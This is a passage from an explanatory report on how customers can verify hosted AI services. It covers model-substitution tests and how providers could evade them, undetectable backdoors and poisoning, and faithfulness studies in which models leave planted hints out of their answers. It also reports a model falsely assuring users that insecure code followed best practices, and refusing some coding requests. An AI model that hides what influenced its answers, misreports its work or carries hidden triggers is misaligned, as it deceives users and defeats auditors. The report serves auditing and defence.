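| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Short | Qwen3.6-27B, run by another company | 0.33 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Qwen3.6-27B, run by another company | 0.69 | 0.93 |
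| Qwen3.8-27B | Long | Qwen3.6-27B, run by its developer | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Short | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Long | Gemma-4-26B-A4B, a cheaper sibling | 1.00 | 1.00 |

All three weak results at 200 requests involve Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release of the advertised model. About 20 of the 200 replies come from the substitute, and for short replies the test flags an endpoint only if more than 7 score above 3. The older release's replies are so similar to its successor's that too few score high enough. In the worst case, even replacing a quarter of the answers raised the test's power to only 0.07. The same old model was much easier to detect when another company ran it, so the substitute's settings matter as well as its weights.

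The test takes two to eight minutes on one graphics chip and incurs less than 16 cents in charges. It can mistake some honest practices for substitution. One provider openly states that it adds its own system prompt, and the test flagged that provider in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% with long ones. The researchers made all the substitutions themselves, so the results measure what the test could catch but not how often providers cheat.

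### Proprietary models and providers that evade tests

Nobody outside the maker has a trusted copy of a proprietary model, but a customer can compare a reseller's answers with those from the maker's official endpoint. Miao and colleagues do this with five simple questions, each asking for a choice from a fixed list of options such as letters, numbers or colours. The tester asks each question 50 times and checks whether the pattern of choices matches the official one, because models differ in which options they choose most often.

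The researchers tried this on 16 models, replacing each with each of the others. For the four advertised models they examined most closely, more than 99.5% of the verdicts were correct. Recording the official pattern for one of those four cost 6 to 96 cents, once, and each audit then cost 0.3 to 4.8 cents. In simulations, the method could also estimate what share of requests went to another model. A customer could use this to check a reseller that says it uses a fallback model only rarely, at busy times. Miao and colleagues warn that a discrepancy may come from an added search tool or a changed setting, and that a black-box test cannot distinguish these from substitution.

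A dishonest provider could recognise such odd questions and send them to the genuine model. Zhu and colleagues designed their test to avoid this by using ordinary prompts, each sent only once. For each prompt, the tester collects one reply from the endpoint and many from the trusted copy, then ranks them all by how typical their wording is of the copy. If the models are the same, the endpoint's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. If its replies cluster at one end across prompts, that suggests a different model. However, the trials with hidden prompts showed that this test is also prone to false alarms.

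A provider could also train a cheap model to imitate the expensive one. Wang and colleagues tried this by training a small Qwen model to copy a larger one's choice of tools. The small model passed when tested on situations from its training but failed on new ones, so testers have good reason to keep some questions secret.

A simpler way for a provider to evade a test is to mix in answers from the advertised model. When Wang and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini, their test no longer detected the substitution once half the answers came from GPT-4o. Detecting a smaller share of replaced answers takes more requests. For a typical pair of commercial models, Zhang, Zhang and Qin needed about 8 requests to reliably distinguish an endpoint that replaced 40% of its answers from one that replaced none, 16 for 20%, 32 for 10% and 64 for 5%. The number of requests doubled each time the share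 halved, but they calculate that it can quadruple for closely related models.

A customer who mainly cares about quality can also send the same questions, with known answers, to the official service and the reseller on the same day and compare the scores. With 100 medical questions, Gemini-2.5-flash's drop from about 84 correct answers on the official service to about 37 through the reseller would have been obvious, even though the model passed its identity check.

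### Proof instead of statistics

Users can't prove that a particular model produced a particular answer unless the provider cooperates. One method is hardware attestation, in which the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip meant to keep out even the computer's owner. The chip computes a hash (a short code that changes if any part of the data changes) of the software and weights it has loaded, then signs the hash with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The user checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the advertised model.

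Attestation adds fairly little computing, because the model still runs only once. But the provider needs suitable chips, and someone independent has to examine the software behind the published hash. Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer and hope nobody has found a way to break into the protected area.

The other method is a cryptographic proof of inference. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, such as a hash, which fixes them without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a mathematical proof that those weights, applied to the user's input, give that answer. The user can check the proof without seeing the weights or trusting the provider's hardware. But producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, because the proof has to cover every step of an enormous calculation.

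Proving only a random sample of answers would take less work than proving them all. Suppose a provider must commit to all its answers before learning which ones it will have to prove. If 10% of them come from a substitute model and the user demands proof for 30 at random, the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. Unlike the statistical tests, this method works just as well when the substitute is closely related to the advertised model.

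Both methods require a lot from providers. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out that verifying each request may conflict with privacy and trade secrets. They propose a compromise for services that show a summary of the model's reasoning. A trusted auditor gives each model a secret list of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. The auditor can later count those words in a summary to check which model wrote it. The count is still statistical evidence, and it covers only the summary, so a provider could have the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer.

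Attestation or a cryptographic proof can confirm that the user received the advertised model, but not that the model is any good. The genuine model may still be inaccurate on the user's cases, give badly calibrated scores or contain a hidden fault. The guarantee also covers only what the hash or proof includes. If the system prompt isn't included, the provider can change it and every check will still pass.

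## Can explanations or outside audits reveal a hidden fault?

Outside audits have exposed serious faults in machine-learning services, but no audit that relies only on inputs and outputs can show that a service has none. A service's own explanations are weaker evidence, because the reason it gives for an answer may not be the real one.

### A false reason that fits the facts

*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) compares a hosted service to a club bouncer who illegally turns a man away because of the colour of his skin but blames his shoes. The man can check that he is wearing those shoes and that he was refused entry, but both facts fit the stated reason.

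A lender's service could do the same. Suppose it sees each applicant's income, savings and age, and wants to hide that it uses age:

1. It makes its decision with all three features.
2. It builds a second, simpler model that ignores age but reaches the same decision for this applicant.
3. It sends the applicant the decision, with an explanation taken from the second model.

An applicant aged 62 might hear that the lender refuses anyone with savings below €5,000. The service can invent a different second model for every request, and suitable ones are easy to find because exactly half of all possible yes-or-no models that ignore age give the required answer for any one applicant. A single explanation therefore can't expose the deception, even if it is true of the applicant's data and consistent with the decision.

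An explanation only supplies a claim to test, but comparing the decisions on several requests can show that the claim is false. If an applicant is refused a loan, supposedly because of a savings rule, and a 49-year-old with the same income and savings gets one, the rule was not the real reason for the refusal. Le Merrer and Trédan call two such cases an incoherent pair: they match on every feature the provider admits to using but get different decisions. If a hidden feature ever changes a decision, at least one such pair exists. Campaigners have long tested for discrimination this way, by sending applicants who differ in only one respect.

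Finding an incoherent pair can take many requests. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on records of 1,000 German bank customers, rated as good or bad credit risks. They treated four of the 24 features as ones a lender might hide: employment, age, being a foreigner, and sex combined with personal status. They then gave each of 50 customers the others' values for these features. Swapping all four changed the rating in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and personal status changed it in 0.27%.

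From these rates they calculate that a user would need 160 pairs in the first case and 2,555 in the second to be 99% confident that the service was not using a hidden feature. The usual formula gives somewhat lower numbers. If each pair has a 4.25% chance of exposing the service, the chance that *n* pairs all miss is 0.9575^*n*, which falls below 1% at 107 pairs. Even 107 pairs is more than a loan applicant could plausibly send, and a provider can limit requests or block profiles that look artificial.

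The low rates also mean that the four features changed few decisions in these networks. A lender that relied heavily on age would be easier to catch.

A provider could therefore give false reasons undetected, which limits what a legal right to an explanation can achieve, but this is not evidence that any provider does so. The closest evidence Le Merrer and Trédan cite is about the Facebook button that tells users why they are seeing an advertisement. Other researchers found its explanations incomplete and potentially misleading, but that does not show that Facebook meant to deceive anyone.

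### Does displayed reasoning show how a model reached its answer?

The reasoning that a language model writes before its answer looks like an explanation. Researchers call it faithful if it reports what actually influenced the answer. They often test this by planting a hint. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with one that pointed to a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked whether its reasoning acknowledged the hint.

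The table covers the five hints that Young added as text. Each could have changed an answer in 5,976 cases. One set of verdicts comes from the language model Claude Sonnet 4, and the other from a keyword search backed by a panel of three models.

| Hint | Answers that switched | Acknowledged, by Claude's verdict | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
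| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data label gives this as the correct answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Claude judged that the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, with rates from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. These figures depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, while Claude decided whether the reasoning relied on the professor's opinion. That difference probably explains most of the 43-point gap in the second row. Some answers may also have changed by chance, in which case there was no influence to report. Chance would matter most for the earlier-conversation hint,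 which changed the fewest answers and was acknowledged least often.

Young set out to extend an earlier study, which found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 25%. His own figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, and he suggests that the difference is partly because his hints were more explicit.

By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the information, though a short answer could also leave it out for brevity. Either way, a customer who sees only the final answer is less likely to see the hint mentioned than one who can also read the reasoning.

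A summary of a model's hidden reasoning gives the user only part of it. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports that Claude's displayed summaries are about a fifth as long as the hidden reasoning, that a cheaper model typically writes such summaries, and that they sometimes miss the substance of the reasoning. A summary can therefore mislead the user even when the hidden reasoning accurately reflects how the model reached its answer.

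Displayed reasoning is a better guide on some tasks than on others. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier work showing that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer right. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer early and keep writing anyway. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 leading models on judging sentiment and on school mathematics. For most general-purpose models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, fewer than 18% of the displayed steps were necessary to the answer, compared with 54% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on mathematics. An unnecessary step may still be correct, since a model can give a sound argument for an answer it would have got right without one.

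A customer can reasonably check the reasoning a service displays for mistakes, such as a wrong sum or a misread document. But reasoning that looks sound is much weaker evidence that nothing improper influenced the answer.

### Planted faults that tests cannot find

A backdoor is a fault that someone plants on purpose and can trigger at will. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, ask whether a customer who pays someone else to train a model could detect one. Their example is a bank that has an outside firm train a model to approve loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on loans kept out of the training data. But the firm knows how to change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves it. The firm could sell this service to applicants.

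"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that, whatever the training method, a dishonest firm can plant a backdoor that no efficient test with black-box access will find. "Efficient" here roughly excludes tests that would take impossibly long, such as trying every input. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most modern cryptography depends on them.

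Without the firm's secret key, a tester has no feasible way to find any input on which the backdoored and honest models differ. Someone who has seen several applications doctored to trigger the backdoor still can't produce a new one. The accuracy tests described earlier still work for randomly chosen loans, but they don't measure how the model handles doctored applications.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, some backdoors are undetectable. Their conclusion that detecting backdoors is impossible is broader than this proof supports, and testers may well find cruder backdoors.

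A provider that runs the model itself doesn't need such sophisticated methods. It can add a few lines of ordinary code that change the answers to chosen requests, or edit the model's instructions, as someone did with Grok. An outside test will catch this only if it happens to include an affected request.

#### Models that are open to inspection

The general proof does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who can examine the model's weights. Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate proof for that case, but it covers only two simple kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. Even an inspector with all the weights and training data can't efficiently tell a backdoored network of these kinds from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a proof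 of concept, does not extend to today's language models, which have many layers, all with weights adjusted by training.

They also consider three ways to make a backdoor harmless without finding it:

- The customer can demand a mathematical proof that the firm carried out the agreed training. The firm would also have to prove that its random numbers were honest, because a backdoor can enter through them. Such proofs take much more computing than the training itself, and they suit a firm that supplies only computing power better than one that also chooses the method.
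- The customer can train the model a little further in the hope of destroying the backdoor. But a dishonest firm can build the model so that further training of the usual kind leaves it unchanged.
- The customer can add small random changes to each input several times and average the answers. This cancels any backdoor that depends on a smaller change than the ones added. A firm that knows about the defence can use a larger change, and adding more noise makes the model less accurate.

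A user with only black-box access can do the averaging but not the other methods. Averaging suits numerical inputs such as images better than text, and it depends on the provider not switching models between requests.

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more hopeful result for one common kind of attack, in which the attacker adds training examples that pair certain inputs with a chosen response. The secret rule for which inputs count as triggers enters the model only through those labels. Kaneko proves that a defender with access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule. If the training procedure could learn the rule from the examples, the defender can learn it by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot use this method to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

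Kaneko's experiments on four language models fitted this. The attack and the defence both worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was hard. However, the defender must first obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier attack, and would need more than black-box access. The result also doesn't cover backdoors that someone writes directly into the weights or plants through the random numbers, as Goldwasser and colleagues do.

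The two papers together show that a good test score can't rule out a deliberate backdoor, and neither can a provider's statement that outsiders have tested the service thoroughly. A customer should not accept either as reassurance. Neither paper is evidence that a provider has planted such a backdoor in a service on sale.

### What more access would allow

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, compare what auditors can do with different kinds of access.

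| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Running test questions and trying to provoke failures |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities | Using that information to guide the search for failures |
| White-box | The weights, the model's internal calculations and the ability to train it further | Calculating which inputs are likely to cause failures, studying how the model works, and bringing out abilities it normally doesn't show |
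| De facto white-box | Permission to run any of these analyses on the provider's computers, without copying the weights | Nearly everything that white-box access allows |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, source code, training data and the provider's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source and choosing better tests |

Their main objection to black-box audits is that a system accepts far too many inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Black-box auditors also can't examine parts of a system separately. If a service refuses a request, for example, they can't tell whether the model or a filter refused it. And when they find a fault, they learn little about its cause or how to fix it.

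Casper and colleagues illustrate the advantage of white-box access with a model that might tailor its answers to the user's politics. An auditor with black-box access can only collect examples in which it doesn't, while one with white-box access can check whether the model's internal calculations record the user's politics at all. If they don't, the model is unlikely to act on the user's politics. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) provide some experimental support. They tried to detect when models had relied on a hint, and found that success depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the model reasoned in readable text.

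White-box methods also have limits. Casper and colleagues accept that the tools for interpreting a model's internals are imperfect, and that nobody has yet scaled a thorough analysis to large models. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that, for at least some networks, full inspection would not be enough to find a backdoor.

Outside-the-box information can be just as valuable. Knowing that Epic's first sepsis model used antibiotics as an input helped explain why its accuracy was misleading. The students' published results were the best evidence against Workado's advertised figure.

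Providers worry that auditors could leak their models. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors could work through a restricted connection or in a secure room at the provider's offices, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. International inspectors already make such visits to nuclear sites. These arrangements require the provider's consent or a legal obligation, so they are more realistic for a regulator or a very large customer than for a firm with an ordinary account.

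#### The case for testing from outside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum that any useful audit needs. It mainly argues that outputs are concrete evidence of how the actual system behaves, whatever goes on inside it. Documents can describe a system inaccurately, and weights leave out the filters and instructions around the model. The paper also accepts that some audits need stronger access, so it disagrees with Casper and colleagues less than it first appears.

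Google took a more extreme position in 2021, when it lobbied the European Union over its planned AI law. According to Casper and colleagues, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as checking inputs against outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

Outside tests have a strong record. The earlier audits of face-labelling services, Epic's first sepsis model and unofficial resellers all found serious faults without access to the models' weights. But in each case the researchers already suspected what might be wrong and knew which inputs to send. Black-box tests work well for confirming a suspected fault but are poor at finding one that nobody has thought of.

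### Code that got worse when the request mentioned Tibet

Outsiders can also discover that an irrelevant detail in a request affects the answer. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), a report by the security company CrowdStrike, describes a test of DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese company. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks under 121 versions of its instructions. One version told the model only that it was a coding assistant. The others added a detail about the customer that was irrelevant to the task, such as that it was a bank or was based in Taiwan. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, for 30,250 requests in total, and had another language model judge whether the code was secure.

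With the plain instructions, 19% of the programs were vulnerable, compared with 27.2% when the instructions said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but the relative increase is 43%, or about 8 percentage points. An earlier entry in an OECD incident database, *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), described nearly twice as many flaws in code for certain groups.

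The Tibet result is fairly weak on its own. Each version of the instructions produced 250 programs, so the comparison is between about 48 and 68 vulnerable programs. A gap that large would occur by chance about 3% of the time, so a few would probably appear among 120 altered versions even if the changes had no effect. The pattern across versions is more convincing, because CrowdStrike reports that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, all made the code significantly less secure. However, it does not say whether it allowed for the number of comparisons.

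The judge was also a language model, and it identified vulnerable code correctly in 91% of the 85 verdicts that a person checked. CrowdStrike tested the published weights to avoid any filters that DeepSeek might add, so the study does not measure what customers of DeepSeek's hosted service receive.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. It suggests that training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content may have taught it to associate these names with something bad, which accidentally affected its programming. CrowdStrike had no way to test this explanation, so the study is evidence that the quality of the code varied, but not of why.

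CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek-R1 illustrate the weakness of a model's own explanations. In one case the model wrote payment software with passwords in the code and errors that would stop it from running, while assuring the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices. In another test it refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong. CrowdStrike could read the hidden reasoning, and sometimes found a detailed plan for the program just before the refusal. A customer who saw only the refusal would not have known that the model had written a plan.

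*SecDrift* (Bharadwaj and Chandramouleeswaran, 2026) found no such effect from less political details. In 5,355 trials, the researchers asked models for code with and without references to industries such as healthcare, energy and nuclear power. Automatic scanners flagged 14.0% of the programs from neutral requests and 11.4% of those from requests that mentioned an industry, a difference small enough to be chance. The study did not test political terms, so it does not contradict CrowdStrike. DeepSeek-R1 also produced code for only 43% of its requests. The scanners missed some faults too. The researchers checked 90 programs from types of task in which the scanners had flagged nothing, and found that 24 were vulnerable.

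Models from outside China can also respond to details that should not matter. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) reports that Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, from the American company NVIDIA, affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China with a probability of 0.91 when the question was in Simplified Chinese characters. The probability was 0.06 for the same sentence in Traditional characters and 0.03 for the English version. NVIDIA states that it tested the model for unwanted bias only in English.

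A user could detect a difference as large as Nemotron's with a handful of paired questions. For a difference like DeepSeek's, where the share of vulnerable programs rose from 19% to 27%, the user would need about 400 programs written with the suspect detail and 400 without it to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the rise. The user would also need a reliable way to judge all 800.

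## What does the user risk by sending the data?

Once the data reaches a hosted service, the user depends on the provider's promises about how it will be handled. The provider may keep a copy, let staff or contractors read it, or have to give it to a court. Other customers can sometimes learn something about the data too. None of this affects the service's answers, so the tests described so far can't show where the data went.

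Encryption does not stop the provider of an ordinary service from reading a user's text, because the service has to decrypt the text before the model can process it. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* describes encryption both in transit and on the company's disks, which guards against eavesdroppers and thieves.

### What business customers are promised

Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained its models on data sent through its API unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps logs, which may include prompts and answers, for up to 30 days to look for abuse. In *API and data retention*, Anthropic promises not to train on stored data without express permission, and not to store conversations by default except for its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a different default, deleting API inputs and outputs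 within 30 days, and a customer can't tell from outside which is correct.

| Step | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API | What the customer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Up to 30 days in abuse logs; some features keep data until the customer deletes it | 30 days for Fable and Mythos models; up to 2 years for flagged conversations | Its own settings, but not whether the provider deleted anything |
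| Human review | Possible for suspected child abuse images under any arrangement, and for flagged text under some | For Fable and Mythos models, a few approved reviewers, for example when software flags a conversation | Eligible Anthropic customers can get logs of staff access |
| Training | Only if the customer opts in | Only with express permission | Almost nothing |
| Subcontractors | OpenAI uses them, and outside tools follow their own rules | On Amazon Bedrock and Google's own version, the cloud company processes the data | Which companies the provider names |
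| Legal demands | Longer storage if the law requires it | The same | Public court records |

A customer could test a provider's promise not to train on customer data by putting an invented name in its data and asking later models about it. But models don't repeat everything they were trained on, so the name's absence from their answers would prove little. Even without a reliable way to check the promise, customers have a reason to believe it, because it is part of a contract and a provider that broke it would risk lawsuits and the loss of large customers.

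OpenAI and Anthropic offer approved customers zero data retention, under which the provider discards the prompt and the answer once it has replied. The arrangement doesn't cover every feature. At OpenAI, uploaded files and fine-tuning data stay until the customer deletes them. Anthropic doesn't block features outside the arrangement, such as batch requests, so a programmer who sends a batch creates a copy that Anthropic keeps for 29 days. Anthropic also keeps the results of its safety classifiers, even when it discards the text.

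Customers who need their data to stay in one country should check whether the provider promises to process it there or only to store it there. OpenAI, for example, can store data in Canada, Japan or Australia but does not promise to run the model there. It charges 10% extra for regional endpoints on recent models.

### The dispute over 30-day storage

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models, even for customers with zero-retention agreements. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will work.

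OpenAI responded in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), which promised to keep offering zero data retention. *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026) contrasted OpenAI's policy with Anthropic's. OpenAI would instead use software to look for patterns of misuse in data that the customer stores, or that OpenAI stores under encryption keys the customer holds. OpenAI's staff would see the type and severity of an alert but not the text.

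Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud accounts and review any alerts themselves. Anthropic doesn't charge for this, but customers pay their cloud company for storage. Until the system is ready, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero data retention on the Fable models, according to its *Covered Models*.

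Both systems reduce the number of people who could read stored text, and a customer that holds the storage or the keys has some control beyond the provider's promise. But the provider's software still reads the data. Both companies can also withdraw zero retention, though OpenAI promises written notice before making a model ineligible for a particular customer.

### Consumer accounts

People who use a personal account get weaker terms. According to BAA Atlas' *Does Claude train on your data?*, Anthropic has trained on consumer chats since August 28, 2025 unless the user opts out. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* states that the company may keep those chats for up to five years, in a form meant not to identify the user. Opting out later stops future training on a user's chats but does not remove the data from models Anthropic has already trained. If the user has training turned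 off, Anthropic removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days.

Some retention rules are the same for consumers and businesses. Anthropic can keep flagged conversations for two years and their safety scores for seven. If a user clicks the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, Anthropic keeps the associated data for five years.

An employee who pastes a client's file into a personal account therefore sends it under the consumer terms, whatever the employer has negotiated.

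### A court order and a breach at a supplier

In May 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs it would otherwise have deleted, because they were potential evidence in copyright lawsuits by The New York Times and other publishers. The order covered consumer ChatGPT conversations, including ones users had deleted, and API data from customers without a zero-data-retention agreement. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users at the time.

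OpenAI no longer had to preserve new logs after September 26, 2025, but it kept some of the data it had already set aside. That November, the judge ordered it to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026.

The preservation order did not cover API customers with zero retention, because OpenAI had stored none of their text. A promise to delete data after 30 days protects users less than zero retention, because a court can suspend the deletion before then.

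The service's suppliers can also expose data about its users. In November 2025 an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used to analyse how people used its API website. The stolen data included API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers. OpenAI said the attacker did not get any prompts, answers, passwords or payment details. When OpenAI disclosed the breach, it did not say how many people were affected. It stopped using Mixpanel, but someone with the stolen names and email addresses could still send API customers convincing fake messages from OpenAI.

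### When a fast reply reveals another customer's text

Language-model services often save the calculations they have done on a prompt. If a later prompt begins with the same text, the service reuses them and replies sooner. This is called prompt caching, and it can leak information if customers share a cache:

1. One customer sends a long prompt, and the service saves its calculations.
2. An attacker sends a prompt that begins with the same text, asks for a single token in reply and times the response.
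3. If the reply is unusually fast, someone has probably sent that text recently.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They used prompts of 5,000 random letters so that nobody else could have sent the same text by chance. For each test, they timed 250 requests that might match a saved prompt and 250 that could not. They reported caching only if a timing difference as large as the one they found would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests.

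Researchers found that eight providers cached prompts. At seven of them (Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks, Lepton, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate), unrelated customers shared a cache. At OpenAI and Azure, this affected only a model that turns text into lists of numbers, mainly for search. OpenAI and Anthropic shared cached prompts for GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku only within a customer's organisation, as their documentation stated.

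After the researchers contacted the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending sharing between organisations or correcting their documentation. OpenAI fixed its leak before the paper came out.

The leak only let an attacker confirm that someone had sent a text the attacker already knew. For short prompts, the timing difference was too small to detect. Gu and colleagues tried to recover an unknown prompt one token at a time but could not do it reliably, because a single wrong guess spoils every later one and the attacker's own guesses enter the cache and look like the victim's text.

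#### The same leak through resellers

Providers that keep their customers' caches separate can still let a reseller's customers share one. OpenRouter normally sends its customers' requests to a provider through its own account, so the provider treats them all as one organisation. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) reports tests of OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks from late 2025. Different accounts did not share a cache when he used the providers directly, but they did at all three when he went through OpenRouter.

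Replies from Fireworks through OpenRouter took an average of 0.386 seconds when another account had already sent a prompt with the same opening, and 0.428 seconds when none had. Groq's responses included the number of tokens read from the cache, so a match could be detected without timing. The leak was much smaller at OpenAI, where 4.8% of the test requests matched another account's text. It disappeared at all three companies when customers gave OpenRouter their own account keys for the provider.

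Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, found the problem on 12 of the 28 OpenRouter model names they tested, which carried 33.7% of the eligible traffic. On one route they also recovered eight consecutive tokens of a secret they had planted, which Gu and colleagues could not do. The secret was one of 65,536 possibilities (16 bits), so recovering it is far from reading a stranger's private text. They warn that the obstacles to longer attacks, such as rate limits and cost, are not security measures.

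A reseller can't always solve this by opening more accounts. Anthropic separates caches by workspace but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation, so a reseller with more customers than that has to make some of them share a workspace. Sun and colleagues recommend attaching each customer's identity to the private part of the prompt, while still sharing public parts such as standard instructions. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%. Slowing down the fast replies would also hide the difference in speed, but *Mirage* (2026) points out that customers would then lose the benefit of caching.

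### Models that remember the training data

Customers who have a service train a model on their records also take a risk, because the finished model can contain those records. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) showed that someone who supplies the training procedure can deliberately hide training data in the model. A model that sorted documents by topic leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents to someone who could read its weights. A model that labelled faces as male or female let someone with only black-box access reconstruct 17 complete photographs. Both models were about as accurate as normally trained ones, so a customer who tested only accuracy would have accepted them.

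In *Robust Membership Encoding*, Song and Shokri (2020) showed that a model can also secretly record whose data it was trained on. They marked 10,000 hospital records during training. Someone with the secret key and the model's weights could later identify those records with a precision of 0.97, and the model's accuracy was unchanged. Being in a dataset can itself be sensitive, for example if the dataset covers only people with a particular disease.

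An ordinary hosted provider does not need these tricks, because it already receives the training file. They matter more when a customer runs someone else's training code on its own computers, or on a secure platform, and believes the data cannot leave. If the customer then publishes the model or sells access to it, the model can reveal the training data to others. Neither paper is evidence that any provider has done this.

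Models can also memorise data by accident. *The Secret Sharer* (2018) found that neural networks often memorise rare details that have nothing to do with their task, even while they are still improving on new data. A customer can test for this by adding an invented secret, such as a fake account number, to the training file and measuring how strongly the finished model favours it over similar numbers. However, a dishonest supplier could easily hide real records from this test.

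### Ways to reveal less

The easiest way to reduce the risk is to send less data. A lender that wants a risk score may need to send an applicant's income and debts but not their name or address. The lender can check on its own test cases whether leaving out fields reduces accuracy. Sending less is harder with free text, because a service can't summarise a medical letter without receiving most of it.

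#### Removing identifiers

Users can remove names and account numbers before they send a document. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026) describes a free open-weight tool for this that a firm can run on its own computers, so the original text never leaves them.

Tools that remove identifying details from data before it is sent have to find nearly all of them. If a tool catches 98% of names and a file contains 50, the chance that it catches them all is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, if the misses are independent.

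Even perfect removal of names may not be enough, because ordinary details can identify someone in combination. Suppose a record gives only a person's sex, date of birth and postal district, and the district has 10,000 residents. Over 80 years there are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. If residents are spread evenly among them, the chance that nobody else in the district shares a given person's combination is

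(1 − 1/58,400)^9,999 ≈ 84%.

Anyone with a list of residents' birth dates could then match most of the records to names. Removing the birth date would help, but a sentence about an unusual job or accident can identify someone just as well.

#### Protected hardware

The protected chips described earlier for proving a model's identity can also hide the user's data from the provider. After the same check, the user encrypts the data so that only the protected area can decrypt it, then sends it.

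Training is harder to protect, because the provider wants to keep its code secret and the customer can't check that this code won't leak the data. Hunt and colleagues designed Chiron to run the secret code inside a second barrier, whose public code both sides can inspect. This hides the data from the provider and the model's design from the customer, and only the customer can query the finished model. They found its speed practical on standard image-recognition tasks. But Chiron did not stop attacks that infer secrets from a chip's timing or memory use, and customers can use it only if the provider offers it.

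#### Computing on encrypted data

Some encryption schemes let the provider calculate an answer without decrypting the input. In one kind, multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encryption of their sum:

E(*a*) × E(*b*) = E(*a* + *b*).

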